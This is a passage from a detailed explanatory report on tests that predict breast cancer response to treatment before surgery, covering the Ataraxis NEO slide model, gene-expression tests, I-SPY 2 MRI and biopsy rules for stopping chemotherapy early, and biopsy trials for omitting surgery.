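NEO's probabilities were fairly well calibrated overall but too low in HER2-positive cancer, where a prediction of 50% should have been about 59%. This is probably because of differences in treatment. Among HER2-positive patients, 28% of the development group had a record of receiving both trastuzumab and pertuzumab, compared with 45% of the test group. NEO doesn't take the drugs as input, so it cannot adjust for them. Treatment data are also a problem for the triple-negative results. Of the 518 test patients with triple-negative cancer, only 48 had a record of immunotherapy, and the regimen was unknown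 for two-thirds.

### Whether the preprint describes the product

Park and colleagues call their model Ataraxis Breast NEO but do not establish that it is the version on sale since April. Park, Howard and Wysocki (2026), who presented the test at a conference in December 2025, describe it as combining features of the tissue's appearance with clinical data. That description fits the two-stage model, but also a simpler one that predicts response directly from the slide. The two scored 0.785 and 0.740 in the preprint, so the difference could matter to a customer.

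The patient numbers don't settle the question. The company reports "over 1,000" development patients, which fits the preprint's 1,080, but its "over 1,500" validation patients exceed the preprint's 1,412. The company's validation patients also include some from prospective clinical trials, whereas all nine groups in the preprint are observational. The trial patients may come from PHERGain and its successor, PHERGain-2, since Park and colleagues cite a companion study that tested NEO in both. The two sets of patients can't be identical in any case, because one of the preprint's groups includes patients diagnosed in 2026, and hardly any of them could have finished chemotherapy and had surgery by 9 April.

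The preprint is therefore the best public evidence about the product, but a doctor who orders the test can't be sure that the 0.79 figure applies to the version sold. After the Duke affair, the Institute of Medicine asked developers to lock a test and validate that one version. Ataraxis could resolve this by stating which version it sells and publishing that version's results on the same slides. Outsiders can't easily test it themselves because the code is proprietary, although the company offers academics access case by case.

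### Studies that keep the score from doctors

Two hospitals have run the test on current patients in silent trials, meaning the results did not influence treatment. Daniel, Buchinger and Biswas, who also co-wrote the preprint, report on 50 women treated in 2025 at Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem. About 17 reached pCR, and the AUC was 0.745 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.89). All 15 triple-negative patients received pembrolizumab, and the AUC among them was 0.77. This is encouraging for using the test with current treatment, but 15 patients are far too few to tell a good test from a poor one. The preprint also includes 73 patients from this hospital, treated during an overlapping period, so some women may appear in both studies.

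The other study (NCT07327970) is still recruiting. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prospective Validation of Ataraxis AI Test for Predicting Treatment Response*, the researchers plan to enrol 150 patients in two stages. They will use the first 30 to find out whether the test fits into a clinic's routine and the rest to measure its accuracy. Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks trials, lists a single site, Incheon St. Mary's Hospital in South Korea. The first patient joined in January 2026, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main results in August 2027.

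If NEO's true AUC is 0.79, a study of this size will probably measure an AUC between 0.71 and 0.87. Results within each subtype will be much less certain, since each will come from perhaps 50 women.

The treating doctors in Incheon won't see a patient's score until the pathologist has assessed the tissue removed at surgery. If they saw it earlier, they could change her treatment and so alter the outcome the score is supposed to predict. For example, a model could label 200 women at random, half as "likely to respond" and half as "unlikely", when each has a 40% chance of pCR on full treatment. If the doctors believed the model and gave the "unlikely" group a lighter regimen that produced pCR in only 20%, the random labels would appear to predict response.

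| Model's label | Women | pCR if all had full treatment | pCR observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to respond | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Unlikely to respond | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The model's observed AUC is 0.62, although its true AUC is 0.5. Twenty women missed a complete response because of the label, and the data would count their residual disease as correct predictions. If the doctors had operated on the second group straight away, those women would have had no pCR result, and nobody would have learned how many could have responded.

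An accurate model can also look wrong. If it identifies women who are unlikely to reach pCR and their doctors give them better drugs, more of them will reach pCR than it predicted.

After revealing the scores, the Incheon researchers will also ask the doctors whether they would have changed the treatment. By then the doctors will know how each patient responded, which may bias their answers. They may find it easy to say they would have ignored a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

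The problem will grow as more doctors order the test, since they order it to see the score. Ataraxis AI has announced a registry that will link its tools' predictions to the outcomes of about 1,000 patients with various cancers. If the patients' doctors have acted on the predictions, the registry will show how patients fare when doctors use the tools, but it won't cleanly measure the tools' accuracy.

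### Other tests on the same biopsy

A French model called Chemo-prAIdict Breast also reads the biopsy slide, but it predicts response directly from the image. The only clinical data it uses is the subtype, and it makes separate predictions for each one. Valderrama, Morel and colleagues describe it under an earlier name in *Breast-NEOprAIdict*. They analysed 928 patients, 438 from a study at 12 French hospitals and 490 from a cancer centre in Dijon. For the external test on the Dijon patients, they removed that centre's patients from the training data, leaving 326 for training. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the sensitivity and specificity they report.

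| Subtype | Patients | With pCR | AUC | Predicted to have pCR | Of these, had pCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive | 220 | 47 | 0.652 | 165 | 41 (25%) |
| ER-positive, HER2-negative | 156 | 6 | 0.814 | 71 | 6 (8%) |
| Triple-negative | 114 | 35 | 0.677 | 73 | 28 (38%) |

The best AUC, 0.814, comes from a group with only six responders, so the true value could plausibly range from about 0.6 to nearly 1. In the other two subtypes, the AUCs are close to NEO's (0.669 and 0.699). Although the patients differ, this suggests that current slide models reach AUCs of roughly 0.65 to 0.70 in the two subtypes where doctors most often give chemotherapy before surgery.

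That is too low to justify withholding treatment. The French model predicted residual disease for 41 triple-negative patients, and seven of them reached pCR.

A laboratory can also measure gene activity directly, from RNA in the biopsy. In *TNBC-DX genomic test in early-stage triple-negative breast cancer*, Martín, Stecklein and colleagues combine the activity of ten immune genes and four genes linked to cell division with tumour size and lymph-node stage. The score runs from 0 to 100, with cutoffs at one third and two thirds of the scale. They developed it on data from 1,259 patients and tested it on 527 others from three trials. The laboratory didn't know the patients' outcomes when it calculated the scores. The company Reveal Genomics funded the study.

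In the two trials without pembrolizumab, 56.3% of patients with high scores reached pCR, compared with 53.6% with medium scores and 22.5% with low scores. The test therefore identifies a third of patients who are less likely to respond, but it barely separates the other two thirds. The three groups alone would give an AUC of about 0.65, and the full score should do somewhat better. The score was also associated with pCR in the third trial, in which 109 patients received pembrolizumab.

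HER2DX, the older test on which the team modelled TNBC-DX, is for HER2-positive cancer. It uses 27 genes in four sets, which reflect immune activity, cell division, hormone-driven growth, and the HER2 gene with its neighbours. Researchers have tested it mainly in trials. *Predicting Complete Response in ERBB2-Positive Breast Cancer* (DocWire News) covers an analysis of 80 patients given paclitaxel, trastuzumab and pertuzumab, in which a higher score was associated with a higher chance of pCR. DiEugenio (2025), in *HER2DX Assay Predicts pCR Following Neoadjuvant THP in HER2+ Breast Cancer*, reports that the score predicted response to a taxane with the same two antibodies better than hormone-receptor status did, while Ki-67 and immune-cell counts did not help predict it.

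Nobody has yet shown whether NEO can match these tests. Park and colleagues built models from the HER2DX genes, but they estimated the genes' activity from slides, which is a poor substitute for measuring it. They plan a direct comparison. If NEO proved equally accurate, it would still be easier to use, because it needs no extra tissue and takes about five minutes of computing per patient.

### The chance of response and the benefit of a drug

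NEO, Chemo-prAIdict and the two gene tests all estimate a patient's chance of response, but choosing between drugs depends on how much that chance differs from one drug to the other. Three hypothetical patients show why this matters.

| | Chance of pCR, usual regimen | Chance of pCR, stronger regimen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 25% | 27% | 2 points |
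| Patient C | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

A perfect model of response to the usual regimen would give patients B and C the same score, 25%. A doctor who gave the stronger drugs to everyone with a low score would help C but expose B to more side effects with almost no added benefit.

A response score does say something about benefit if a drug multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the correction for pembrolizumab assumed. Patients in the middle of the scale then gain most. With that correction, a 50% chance of pCR rises by 14 points, but a 10% chance rises by only 6 and a 90% chance by only 4. Researchers can check the assumption by adding the choice of drug to a logistic regression:

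$$Z = a + b \cdot \text{score} + c \cdot \text{drug} + d \cdot (\text{score} \times \text{drug})$$

Here "drug" is 1 for patients on the new regimen and 0 for those on the old one. If $b$ is above zero, patients with higher scores respond more often, which is all an AUC reflects. If $c$ is above zero, the new drug helps when the score is zero. Only $d$, the interaction, shows whether the drug's effect on the odds changes with the score. The test works best when researchers assign the drugs at random, because doctors otherwise choose them for reasons that may also affect response.

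Ataraxis has run this kind of test for another product, CTX, which concerns chemotherapy after surgery in HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer. In *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction*, Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues (2026) estimate each patient's risk of recurrence with and without chemotherapy and take the difference. They tested CTX on 1,994 patients. Among those with a predicted benefit of at least two percentage points, chemotherapy was associated with fewer recurrences (hazard ratio 0.42, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.88). Among the others, it made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.40, 0.77 to 2.57). The interaction was highly significant. But doctors decided who received chemotherapy, so the comparison was not randomized. The team weighted the patients to make the two groups comparable, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

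Park and colleagues report no such test for NEO. They write that their results alone "cannot inform specific treatment decisions" and suggest a later version that would predict pCR under each possible treatment. The launch announcement is easier to misread, because the company lists the choice of regimen among the decisions that doctors now base on average response rates, then offers a test that gives a single probability rather than one for each regimen.

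PHERGain could help to answer the question for HER2-positive cancer. The trial randomly assigned patients to trastuzumab and pertuzumab with or without chemotherapy, and *HER2DX Genomic Assay in HER2-Positive Early Breast Cancer* (2024) reports HER2DX measurements from its biopsies. The NEO companion study used the same trial, and Park and colleagues report that the predictions stayed accurate when patients received less chemotherapy. However, a score can be accurate in both groups without showing who needs chemotherapy. If chemotherapy raised the pCR rate by 20 percentage points at every level of the score, the score would give doctors no reason to treat one patient differently from another. If chemotherapy made no difference for patients above a certain score, doctors could consider leaving it out for them, provided that longer follow-up showed no extra recurrences.

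## Stopping chemotherapy early: MRI and biopsy in the I-SPY 2 trial

Doctors learn more about a tumour once treatment has started, because they can see whether it shrinks. In the American I-SPY 2 trial, they scan it repeatedly with MRI. Since 2020, they have offered some patients surgery without the last part of their chemotherapy, based on the scans and a second biopsy.

I-SPY 2 has tested new drugs since 2010 in patients with stage II or III breast cancer and a high risk of recurrence. In the original design, patients received paclitaxel for 12 weeks, most of them with an experimental drug, then four cycles of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, then surgery. Doxorubicin, an anthracycline, can damage the heart and occasionally causes leukaemia, so the trial's leaders want to let patients skip the second stage where possible. *I-SPY 2.2*, by Esserman, DeMichele and colleagues, also cites the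 finding that more chemotherapy after a pCR does not improve survival.

### Functional tumour volume

Radiologists often judge response by a tumour's longest diameter, but a tumour can break up into scattered islands without that diameter shrinking. I-SPY 2 instead measures functional tumour volume, the volume of tissue that takes up contrast agent as a growing tumour does. According to *MRI-Based Model for Personalizing Neoadjuvant Treatment in Breast Cancer* (2025), the change in this volume during treatment predicts pCR better than the diameter or a physical examination.

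A radiologist or trained coordinator draws a three-dimensional box around the tumour. Software then reads the brightness of every point in the box at three moments: before the injection ($S_0$), about two and a half minutes after it ($S_1$) and about seven and a half minutes after it ($S_2$). From these it calculates the percentage enhancement (PE) and the signal enhancement ratio (SER):

$$PE = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{S_0} \times 100\% \qquad SER = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{S_2 - S_0}$$

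The software counts a point as tumour if its PE is above 70% and its SER is above 0. The table applies the rule to three invented points.

| $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | PE | SER | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190 | 175 | 90% | 1.2 | Yes |
| 100 | 150 | 180 | 50% | 0.6 | No, too little early enhancement |
| 100 | 180 | 95 | 80% | −16 | No, SER below 0 |

Most of the excluded points fall below the 70% cutoff. A point that passes it can have a negative SER only if it later becomes darker than it was before the injection, probably because the patient moved. The functional tumour volume is the combined volume of all the counted points. At the coarsest resolution the trial allows, one cubic centimetre contains about 200 points.

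Hospitals must scan each patient with the same type of machine, magnet strength and brand of contrast agent every time, and the software applies the same box size and cutoffs to all her scans. The main measurement is the percentage change from her first scan, so many of the differences between hospitals that may have caused problems for the MAMA-MIA entries should cancel out. Staff still use some judgement, because they draw the box by hand and can adjust the two cutoffs on the first scan if the result looks wrong.

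### From shrinkage to a probability

The 2025 analysis included 814 patients who joined the trial between 2010 and 2016, 289 of whom (36%) had pCR. Each had a scan before treatment, one after about three weeks and one after about 12 weeks, just before the anthracycline stage. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each subtype, choosing predictors from the starting volume and the percentage changes at three and 12 weeks. Most models used the change at 12 weeks. The model for HR-positive, HER2-positive cancer used only the change at three weeks, because the later scan did not improve it.

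One patient with HR-negative, HER2-positive cancer had a functional tumour volume of 38 cubic centimetres before treatment, 13 after three weeks and 3 after 12 weeks. The model for her subtype gave a 70% chance of pCR. In a patient with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer, the volume fell by 71%, from 150 to 75 to 44 cubic centimetres. The model for her subtype gave only an 18% chance, because these tumours rarely disappear.

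Stopping chemotherapy early is worthwhile only if a prediction of pCR is usually right, so the researchers set a minimum PPV and then measured how many patients with pCR the model still identified.

| Subtype | pCR rate | AUC | Sensitivity at PPV 50% | At PPV 70% | At PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 66% | 0.73 | 100% | 87% | 45% |
| Triple-negative | 45% | 0.74 | 98% | 52% | 4% |
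| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 39% | 0.68 | 78% | 16% | 8% |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | 20% | 0.70 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All patients, one model | 36% | | 90% | 29% | 10% |

The AUC of 0.74 in triple-negative cancer is clearly better than the 0.65 of the clinical equations, so watching the tumour shrink adds information, but not enough to decide to stop chemotherapy. At a required PPV of 90%, the model would identify only 4 of every 100 triple-negative patients with pCR. MRI alone could be useful at that level only in HR-negative, HER2-positive cancer. That was the smallest group, and its 45% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%.

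More scans of the same kind are unlikely to change this much. Li, Newitt and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting breast cancer response to neoadjuvant treatment using multi-feature MRI*, also used the scan taken just before surgery, and their volume models reached nearly the same AUCs, 0.67 to 0.74. Combining several kinds of MRI measurement improved the predictions. Scans taken earlier are less informative. In the German ADAPT trials, an MRI response after three weeks had a PPV of 41% to 53%, depending on the subtype.

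The models were also trained on a different outcome from the one doctors need to predict. All 814 patients had the anthracycline stage before surgery, so "pCR" in the training data means no cancer after the complete course, whereas a patient who stops at 12 weeks needs to have no cancer at 12 weeks. If the anthracycline cleared the last cancer cells from some of these tumours, the training data label those patients as pCR even though stopping early would have been a mistake. The researchers therefore expect the models to perform less well in actual use.

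### Patients without a usable scan

The analysis started with 990 patients. The researchers excluded 99 because the pathology result or subtype was missing. Of the other 891, 77 (9%) lacked a usable set of scans. Of these, 49 were missing at least one scan and 28 had poor images: 15 because the hospital had not followed the protocol, nine because of movement or other artefacts, three because of a weak signal and one because the scanner had not suppressed the signal from fat.

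About 29% of the 77 excluded patients had pCR, compared with 36% of those analyzed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding them probably did not distort the accuracy estimate much, but it does affect how many patients the rule can help. A model that needs three good scans cannot be used for a patient if any scan fails. If each scan fails 3% of the time, about 9% of patients will lack a full set of three, and about 14% will lack a full set of five. These shares would probably be higher in ordinary hospitals, because in I-SPY 2 a central laboratory checks the images.

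A prediction rule therefore needs a default for patients it can't assess. In I-SPY 2, the obvious default is to continue chemotherapy as planned. These patients lose the chance to stop early, but they are not exposed to undertreatment.

### Adding a biopsy

Since MRI alone was not accurate enough, the investigators added a core biopsy at 12 weeks. The doctor uses a hollow needle to remove thin cylinders of tissue from around the metal clip that marks the original tumour. A patient may skip the anthracycline stage only if the MRI model puts her chance of pCR above the cutoff for her subtype and the pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the biopsy. All other patients continue chemotherapy without interruption.

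In a pilot study of 87 patients, this combined rule had a PPV of 92% (range 83% to 100%) and a sensitivity of 53%. It used the MRI cutoffs that give a PPV of only 50%, so the scan left most of the decision to the biopsy. With the figures from the 814 patients, the MRI step would let through:

- all patients with HR-negative, HER2-positive cancer
- about 88% of those with triple-negative cancer
- about 61% of those with HR-positive, HER2-positive cancer
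- about 8% of those with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer

MRI would therefore not rule out early stopping for any patients with HR-negative, HER2-positive cancer, so the decision would depend on the biopsy alone. Most patients with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer would be ruled out by MRI before a pathologist examined the tissue.

The sensitivity of 53% may make the rule look worse than it is. Among 1,000 patients, about 324 who go on to have pCR and 324 who do not would pass the MRI step. To match the pilot's results, the biopsy must then exclude about 307 of those with residual disease, but also about 133 of those who go on to have pCR. Many of those 133 probably still had cancer at 12 weeks and lost it during the anthracycline stage. If so, continuing chemotherapy was the right decision, although the sensitivity calculation counts them as missed.

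### Is the rule worth using?

PPV and sensitivity pull in opposite directions, so they don't show directly whether a rule does more good than harm. Net benefit combines them. It counts the patients who stop correctly, subtracts those who stop wrongly after multiplying them by a weight $w$, and divides by the number of patients:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct stops} - w \times \text{wrong stops}}{\text{all patients}}$$

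The weight is the number of patients one would want to spare the drugs for each patient wrongly denied them. Giving everyone the full treatment has a net benefit of 0. If one wrong stop counts as much as nine correct ones, a rule needs a PPV above 90% to do better than that.

The table applies the accuracy figures from the 814 patients and from the pilot study to the same hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 360 of whom have pCR.

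| Rule | Correct stops | Wrong stops | Net benefit, $w$ = 9 | Net benefit, $w$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop everybody | 360 | 640 | −5.40 | −0.92 |
| MRI alone, PPV 70% | 104 | 45 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| MRI alone, PPV 90% | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| MRI and biopsy | 191 | 17 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

With a weight of nine, MRI alone is no better than treating everyone. The combined rule has a net benefit of 0.04, equivalent to sparing about 40 patients in 1,000 the anthracycline with no wrong stops. But at a PPV of 83%, the low end of the pilot's range, there would be 39 wrong stops per 1,000 patients and the net benefit would fall to −0.16. The pilot's PPV is probably based on only about 20 patients who met the rule, so one more error would have lowered it by about five points.

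The weight is a judgement, and nine may be too high for this decision. A patient who wrongly stops chemotherapy early has surgery at once, the pathologist finds the remaining cancer, and her doctors can still give her the anthracycline or a newer drug afterwards. With a weight of two, the combined rule is clearly worthwhile. The weight would have to be much higher if doctors used the same prediction to omit surgery.

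### What happened when doctors acted on it

Between January 2020 and June 2022, 172 patients in I-SPY 2 agreed to the scans and the extra biopsy and went on to surgery. The investigators gave the result to the patient and her doctor, who decided together whether to skip the anthracycline. Of the 171 patients with full results, 51 met the rule, and 40 of those 51 skipped the anthracycline. The investigators judged the outcome by residual cancer burden, counting both pCR and class 1 (minimal remaining cancer) as a good result.

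| Group | Patients | pCR or class 1 | Class 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the rule, skipped the anthracycline | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Met the rule, had the anthracycline | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Did not meet the rule, skipped it | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Did not meet the rule, had it | 98 | 45 | 53 |

The 40 patients in the first row are the cleanest test of the rule because nothing came between the prediction and the operation. The rule was right for 38 of them (95%), though the true figure could plausibly be from 83% to 99%. But 10 of the 22 patients who skipped the drugs without meeting the rule had a substantial amount of cancer left. The rule therefore separates patients who can stop chemotherapy early from those who should not.

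However, some of the 38 may have had class 1 disease, so 95% is not the PPV for pCR. Class 1 disease matters little in HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer but worsens the outlook in triple-negative cancer. The results also end at surgery, so they don't show whether the 40 patients had more recurrences without the anthracycline, which might have killed stray cancer cells elsewhere in the body. Even if 5% of such patients relapse within three years, that is only two of the 40, too few for a useful comparison.

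The current version of the trial, I-SPY 2.2, gives the rule a larger role. Patients start with a new drug and no standard chemotherapy (block A), then receive a taxane-based regimen chosen by subtype (block B) and finally the anthracycline (block C). Patients who meet the rule after block A or block B can go straight to surgery. The hospitals return the predictions under an investigational device exemption, the FDA permission that the Duke researchers never obtained.

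*Datopotamab–deruxtecan in early-stage breast cancer* (Khoury, Meisel and colleagues, 2024) describes the first group of patients in this version. All 103 started with datopotamab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug into tumour cells. After block A, 21 met the rule and 20 of them went to surgery. Another 19 left the treatment sequence at that point without a prediction of pCR, making 39 in all. A Medicom conference report, *High pCR rate after neoadjuvant Dato-DXd plus durvalumab therapy*, had reported that 33 patients went to surgery on a favourable prediction.

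Eighteen patients had pCR after block A. If all of them were among the 20 who followed the rule, its PPV was 90%, and it was lower if any were among the other 19. At a weight of nine, the rule therefore breaks even at best.

The early departures also make the strategy hard to judge as a whole. In triple-negative cancer, the estimated pCR rate across all three blocks was 52%, compared with 65% for the best earlier regimens in I-SPY 2. Khoury and colleagues found a rate of 66% among patients who had followed the recommendations, but this probably overstates how well the strategy works because it excludes patients who went to surgery with a poor prediction, many of whom would have had cancer left. The investigators now review in real time any plan to operate on a patient who hasn't met the rule, and say that adherence has improved in later groups.

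A later group of 105 patients did better (Feldman, 2026, *Rilvegostomig/T-DXd Shows Promise in Immune-Positive HER2- Early Breast Cancer*). They started with trastuzumab deruxtecan and an immunotherapy drug. Among those with immune-positive tumours, meaning a gene-expression pattern that predicts a response to immunotherapy, 72% reached pCR, and 97% of these reached it before the anthracycline. The estimated pCR rates were about the same as in patients who went directly to chemotherapy and immunotherapy, so the new drugs replaced chemotherapy without an apparent loss of response. The new drugs have their own risks, and 12 patients developed lung inflammation during block A, though all recovered. In immune-negative tumours, the drugs alone produced pCR in an estimated 3% to 8%, so doctors have to choose the right patients before the MRI rule can help.

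### Switching drugs after a poor early response

The same scans can show that a treatment isn't working. In I-SPY 2.2, a patient may move to the next treatment block early if her functional tumour volume has fallen by less than 30% after three weeks and by less than 65% after six. She then avoids further side effects from drugs that are doing little and sooner starts others that may work better.

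Onishi, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective performance of an MRI algorithm for early re-direction of breast cancer*, tested this rule on 159 patients who joined I-SPY 2 between October 2021 and June 2022. They could measure the early change in 146 of them. Here a "positive" result is a prediction of class 2 or 3 residual disease.

| Fall in volume | Patients | Class 2 or 3 at surgery |
|---|---|---|
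| More than 30% at three weeks | 96 | 37 (39%) |
| Less than 30% at three weeks, less than 65% at six | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| Less than 30% at three weeks, more than 65% at six | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Less than 30% at three weeks, no six-week scan | 15 | 10 (67%) |

The researchers report a PPV of 93% and a sensitivity of 83%. The sensitivity covers only slow responders who had the six-week scan. Of these, 30 had poor outcomes, and the rule identified 25. Of all 146 patients, 77 had class 2 or 3 disease, so the 25 it identified were 32% of the total with poor outcomes. Most of the others had looked like good responders at three weeks. The trial began requiring the six-week scan for slow responders the month the study started, but 15 of the 50 slow responders did not have one.

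The PPV is high enough to make switching a reasonable suggestion, and only two patients would have left a treatment that was working. But a high PPV does not show that switching helps, because a tumour that barely responds to one drug may also resist the next, as patient B's did in the hypothetical comparison of regimens. Although 19 patients in the datopotamab group left block A early, the trial did not randomise slow responders to switch or stay, so their results can't show what they gained by switching. Measuring that would require a trial that randomly assigns half of the slow responders to continue the original drugs.

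### Trials that followed patients after the scan

Two European trials in HER2-positive cancer, PHERGain and TRAIN-3, used scans to determine treatment and made survival without recurrence a main outcome. In both, doctors applied a simple rule to the images instead of using a trained model.

| | I-SPY 2 stopping rule | PHERGain | TRAIN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | High-risk, all subtypes | HER2-positive | HER2-positive |
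| Test | MRI and biopsy at 12 weeks | PET scan after two cycles (six weeks) | MRI after every three cycles (nine weeks) |
| Good response | Skip the anthracycline | Continue two HER2 antibodies without chemotherapy | Stop and operate |
| Poor response | Continue as planned | Add chemotherapy | Continue, up to nine cycles |
| Comparison group | None for the rule | 71 patients on standard chemotherapy | None |
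| Main outcome | Cancer found at surgery | pCR, and survival free of invasive disease at three years | Event-free survival at three years |

In PHERGain, 285 patients started on the two antibodies alone. PET scans, which measure how much radioactive sugar the tumour absorbs, showed a fall of at least 40% in 227 patients (80%). These patients continued without chemotherapy, and 86 of them (38%) had pCR. The scan therefore predicted pCR poorly, and its net benefit with a weight of nine would be far below zero. Yet 94.8% of the 285 patients were alive without invasive disease three years after surgery.

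The outcome was good because patients received chemotherapy after surgery when the pathologist found cancer that the scan had missed. The scan therefore only had to identify patients who could safely delay chemotherapy. This supports a weight well below nine for decisions that surgery will check.

PHERGain doesn't prove that the lighter strategy is equally effective. The investigators compared the 94.8% with a fixed benchmark. The figure was 98.3% among the 71 patients who had chemotherapy from the start, but that group is too small to show whether the difference is real.

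The 467 patients in TRAIN-3 received paclitaxel, carboplatin and the two HER2 antibodies until the tumour was no longer visible on MRI. About a third reached that point within three cycles and could have surgery after nine weeks instead of 27. Among all patients whose tumours disappeared on MRI, 87% of those with HR-negative cancer had pCR at surgery, compared with 53% of those with HR-positive cancer. I-SPY 2 found the same difference between the two groups, which suggests that it comes from tumour biology rather than from one method of measurement. The first results covered response, at a median follow-up of little more than two years, so they could not yet show the effect on survival.

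Doctors can also operate on everyone after a short course, without predicting who has responded. The CompassHER2-pCR trial gave 2,175 patients with HER2-positive cancer 12 weeks of a taxane and two HER2 antibodies before surgery. According to CURE's *Tumor Traits May Predict Who Responds to Lighter HER2+ Breast Cancer Chemo* (2026), 43.8% had no invasive cancer left. The pathologist identifies these patients with far more certainty than a scan could. The other 56% still had cancer at surgery, and some of them might have had pCR, or a smaller operation, with a longer course. Researchers would have to show that a scan-based rule can pick out enough of them to justify the extra scans and biopsies.

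The I-SPY 2 rule still needs to be tested in a trial that randomises patients who meet it to have the anthracycline or skip it. If 95% of them would be free of distant recurrence after three years, the trial would need about 300 patients in each arm to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points. Since about 30% of patients meet the rule, investigators would have to assess about 2,000. Ruling out a drop of more than three points would take about 830 patients in each arm and 5,500 assessments, roughly two and a half times the number of patients I-SPY 2 enrolled in its first 12 years.

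## Leaving out surgery when no cancer seems to remain

Patients who stop chemotherapy early in I-SPY 2 still have surgery, so the pathologist finds any cancer that the scan and biopsy missed. Patients who skip surgery lose that check. Surgeons are nevertheless looking for ways to omit the operation because about 60% of patients with triple-negative or HER2-positive cancer now reach pCR (Kuerer, Valero and colleagues, 2025, *Selective Elimination of Breast Surgery for Invasive Breast Cancer*). Surgery removes no invasive cancer from these patients but can harm them. About 30% of women who have part of the breast and some lymph nodes removed report moderate, lasting pain two years later, according to *RESPONDER AI*, the German Research Foundation's (DFG) summary of a trial it funds.

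Scans can't identify these patients reliably. Ultrasound and mammography miss about 20% of remaining cancers, while MRI and PET miss fewer but often suggest cancer where there is none (*Breast and axillary surgery after neoadjuvant systemic treatment*). *Optimizing Post-Neoadjuvant Treatment in Early Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* describes two older groups in Britain and France, of 136 and 100 patients, whose tumours had vanished on ultrasound. Five years later, cancer had come back in the breast or nearby in 21% and 23% of those who had only radiotherapy, compared with 10% of those who also had surgery. Survival was similar, and chance could explain the gap in recurrences (p = 0.09 and 0.06), but it is large enough that most surgeons would take it into account.

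### Counting the cancers a biopsy misses

A biopsy of the place where the tumour was might do better. A vacuum-assisted biopsy is like the core biopsy in I-SPY 2, except that suction draws the cores of tissue into the needle. If the cores contain cancer, the patient needs surgery. This result is very dependable. In *Minimally Invasive Breast Biopsy After Neoadjuvant Systemic Treatment*, surgery confirmed remaining cancer in all 73 patients whose biopsy had shown it. The danger is that the biopsy finds no cancer in a patient who still has some.

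Researchers therefore measure the false-negative rate, which is the share of patients with remaining cancer whose cancer the test misses. They also report specificity, the share of patients without remaining cancer whom the test correctly clears. A test that classified every patient as needing surgery would have a false-negative rate of zero but also a specificity of zero.

Neither figure is the risk that a woman with a clear biopsy still has cancer. That risk, like a model's PPV, also depends on how common pCR is. Suppose a test misses 10% of remaining cancers and gives a clear result to 85% of patients without cancer. If 60% of the patients tested have no cancer left, about 7% of those with a clear result will still have cancer. If only 10% have no cancer left, as in HR-positive, HER2-negative disease, more than half of those with a clear result will still have cancer.

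### RESPONDER

The largest test of this biopsy is the RESPONDER trial, which Heidelberg University led at 21 sites in Germany. Heil, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe its design in *RESPONDER*. Patients with any tumour subtype could join if imaging showed at least a partial response. Each had the biopsy and then standard surgery. The surgeon and the patient didn't learn the biopsy result until the pathologist had examined the surgical tissue, so the result could not affect the operation.

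The team had to decide in advance what share of remaining cancers the biopsy could acceptably miss, and nobody knew the right limit for the breast. They borrowed a limit of 10% from trials of lymph-node surgery, in which missing that share of affected nodes had not worsened survival. They needed 238 patients with remaining cancer to show that the rate was below 10% if the true rate was 5%, so they planned to enrol 600 patients in all. Because the whole range of uncertainty around the measured rate had to lie below 10%, the biopsy could miss cancer in only about 14 of the 238 (6%).

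*Diagnosing Pathologic Complete Response in the Breast after Neoadjuvant Systemic Treatment*, by Heil, Pfob and colleagues, reports on 398 of the 452 women who enrolled. The biopsy clearly failed to rule out remaining cancer. It missed 37 of 208 remaining cancers, or 17.8% (95% interval 12.8% to 23.7%). Of the 199 women whose biopsy found no cancer, nearly one in five still had it.

Most of the missed cancers were small or sparse. In 12 of the 37 women, only in situ cancer remained, which the trial counted as residual disease. In 20, the remaining tumour measured less than 5 mm. In 19 of the 25 women with invasive cancer, cancer cells made up no more than a tenth of the tumour bed. A shrinking tumour can leave scattered islands of cells, and a needle sampling one spot can pass between them. Heil and colleagues judged that 19 of the 37 missed diagnoses might have been avoidable.

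They also looked for better versions of the test. The biopsy missed no cancers when doctors used the widest needle, but the published interval (0% to 18.5%) implies that only 18 women with remaining cancer had that needle, so its true miss rate could be as high as the trial's average. Combining the biopsy with imaging missed 13 of 208 cancers (6.2%), but the interval reached 10.5%, so this test would also have failed, narrowly.

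Koelbel, Pfob and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuum-Assisted Breast Biopsy After Neoadjuvant Systemic Treatment*, lowered the rate to 3 of 104 (2.9%) in the same data. They excluded women whose first biopsy showed in situ cancer beside the invasive tumour, and women with tumours in separate parts of the breast. They also accepted a clear biopsy only if an X-ray of the cores showed that the needle had removed the marker clip.

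The clip rule accounts for most of the improvement. The biopsy missed nearly the same share of cancers in women with in situ cancer at the start (18 of 92) as in the others (19 of 116), and excluding patients would by itself have lowered the rate of missed cancers only to about 14%. But the clip rule also cut the specificity from 85% to 35%, so most women without cancer would still have had surgery. Koelbel and colleagues derived and tested their rules on the same 37 missed cancers, so the rate in new patients would probably be higher than 2.9%.

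### Other biopsy trials

Several other teams have compared a biopsy with surgery in the same patients.

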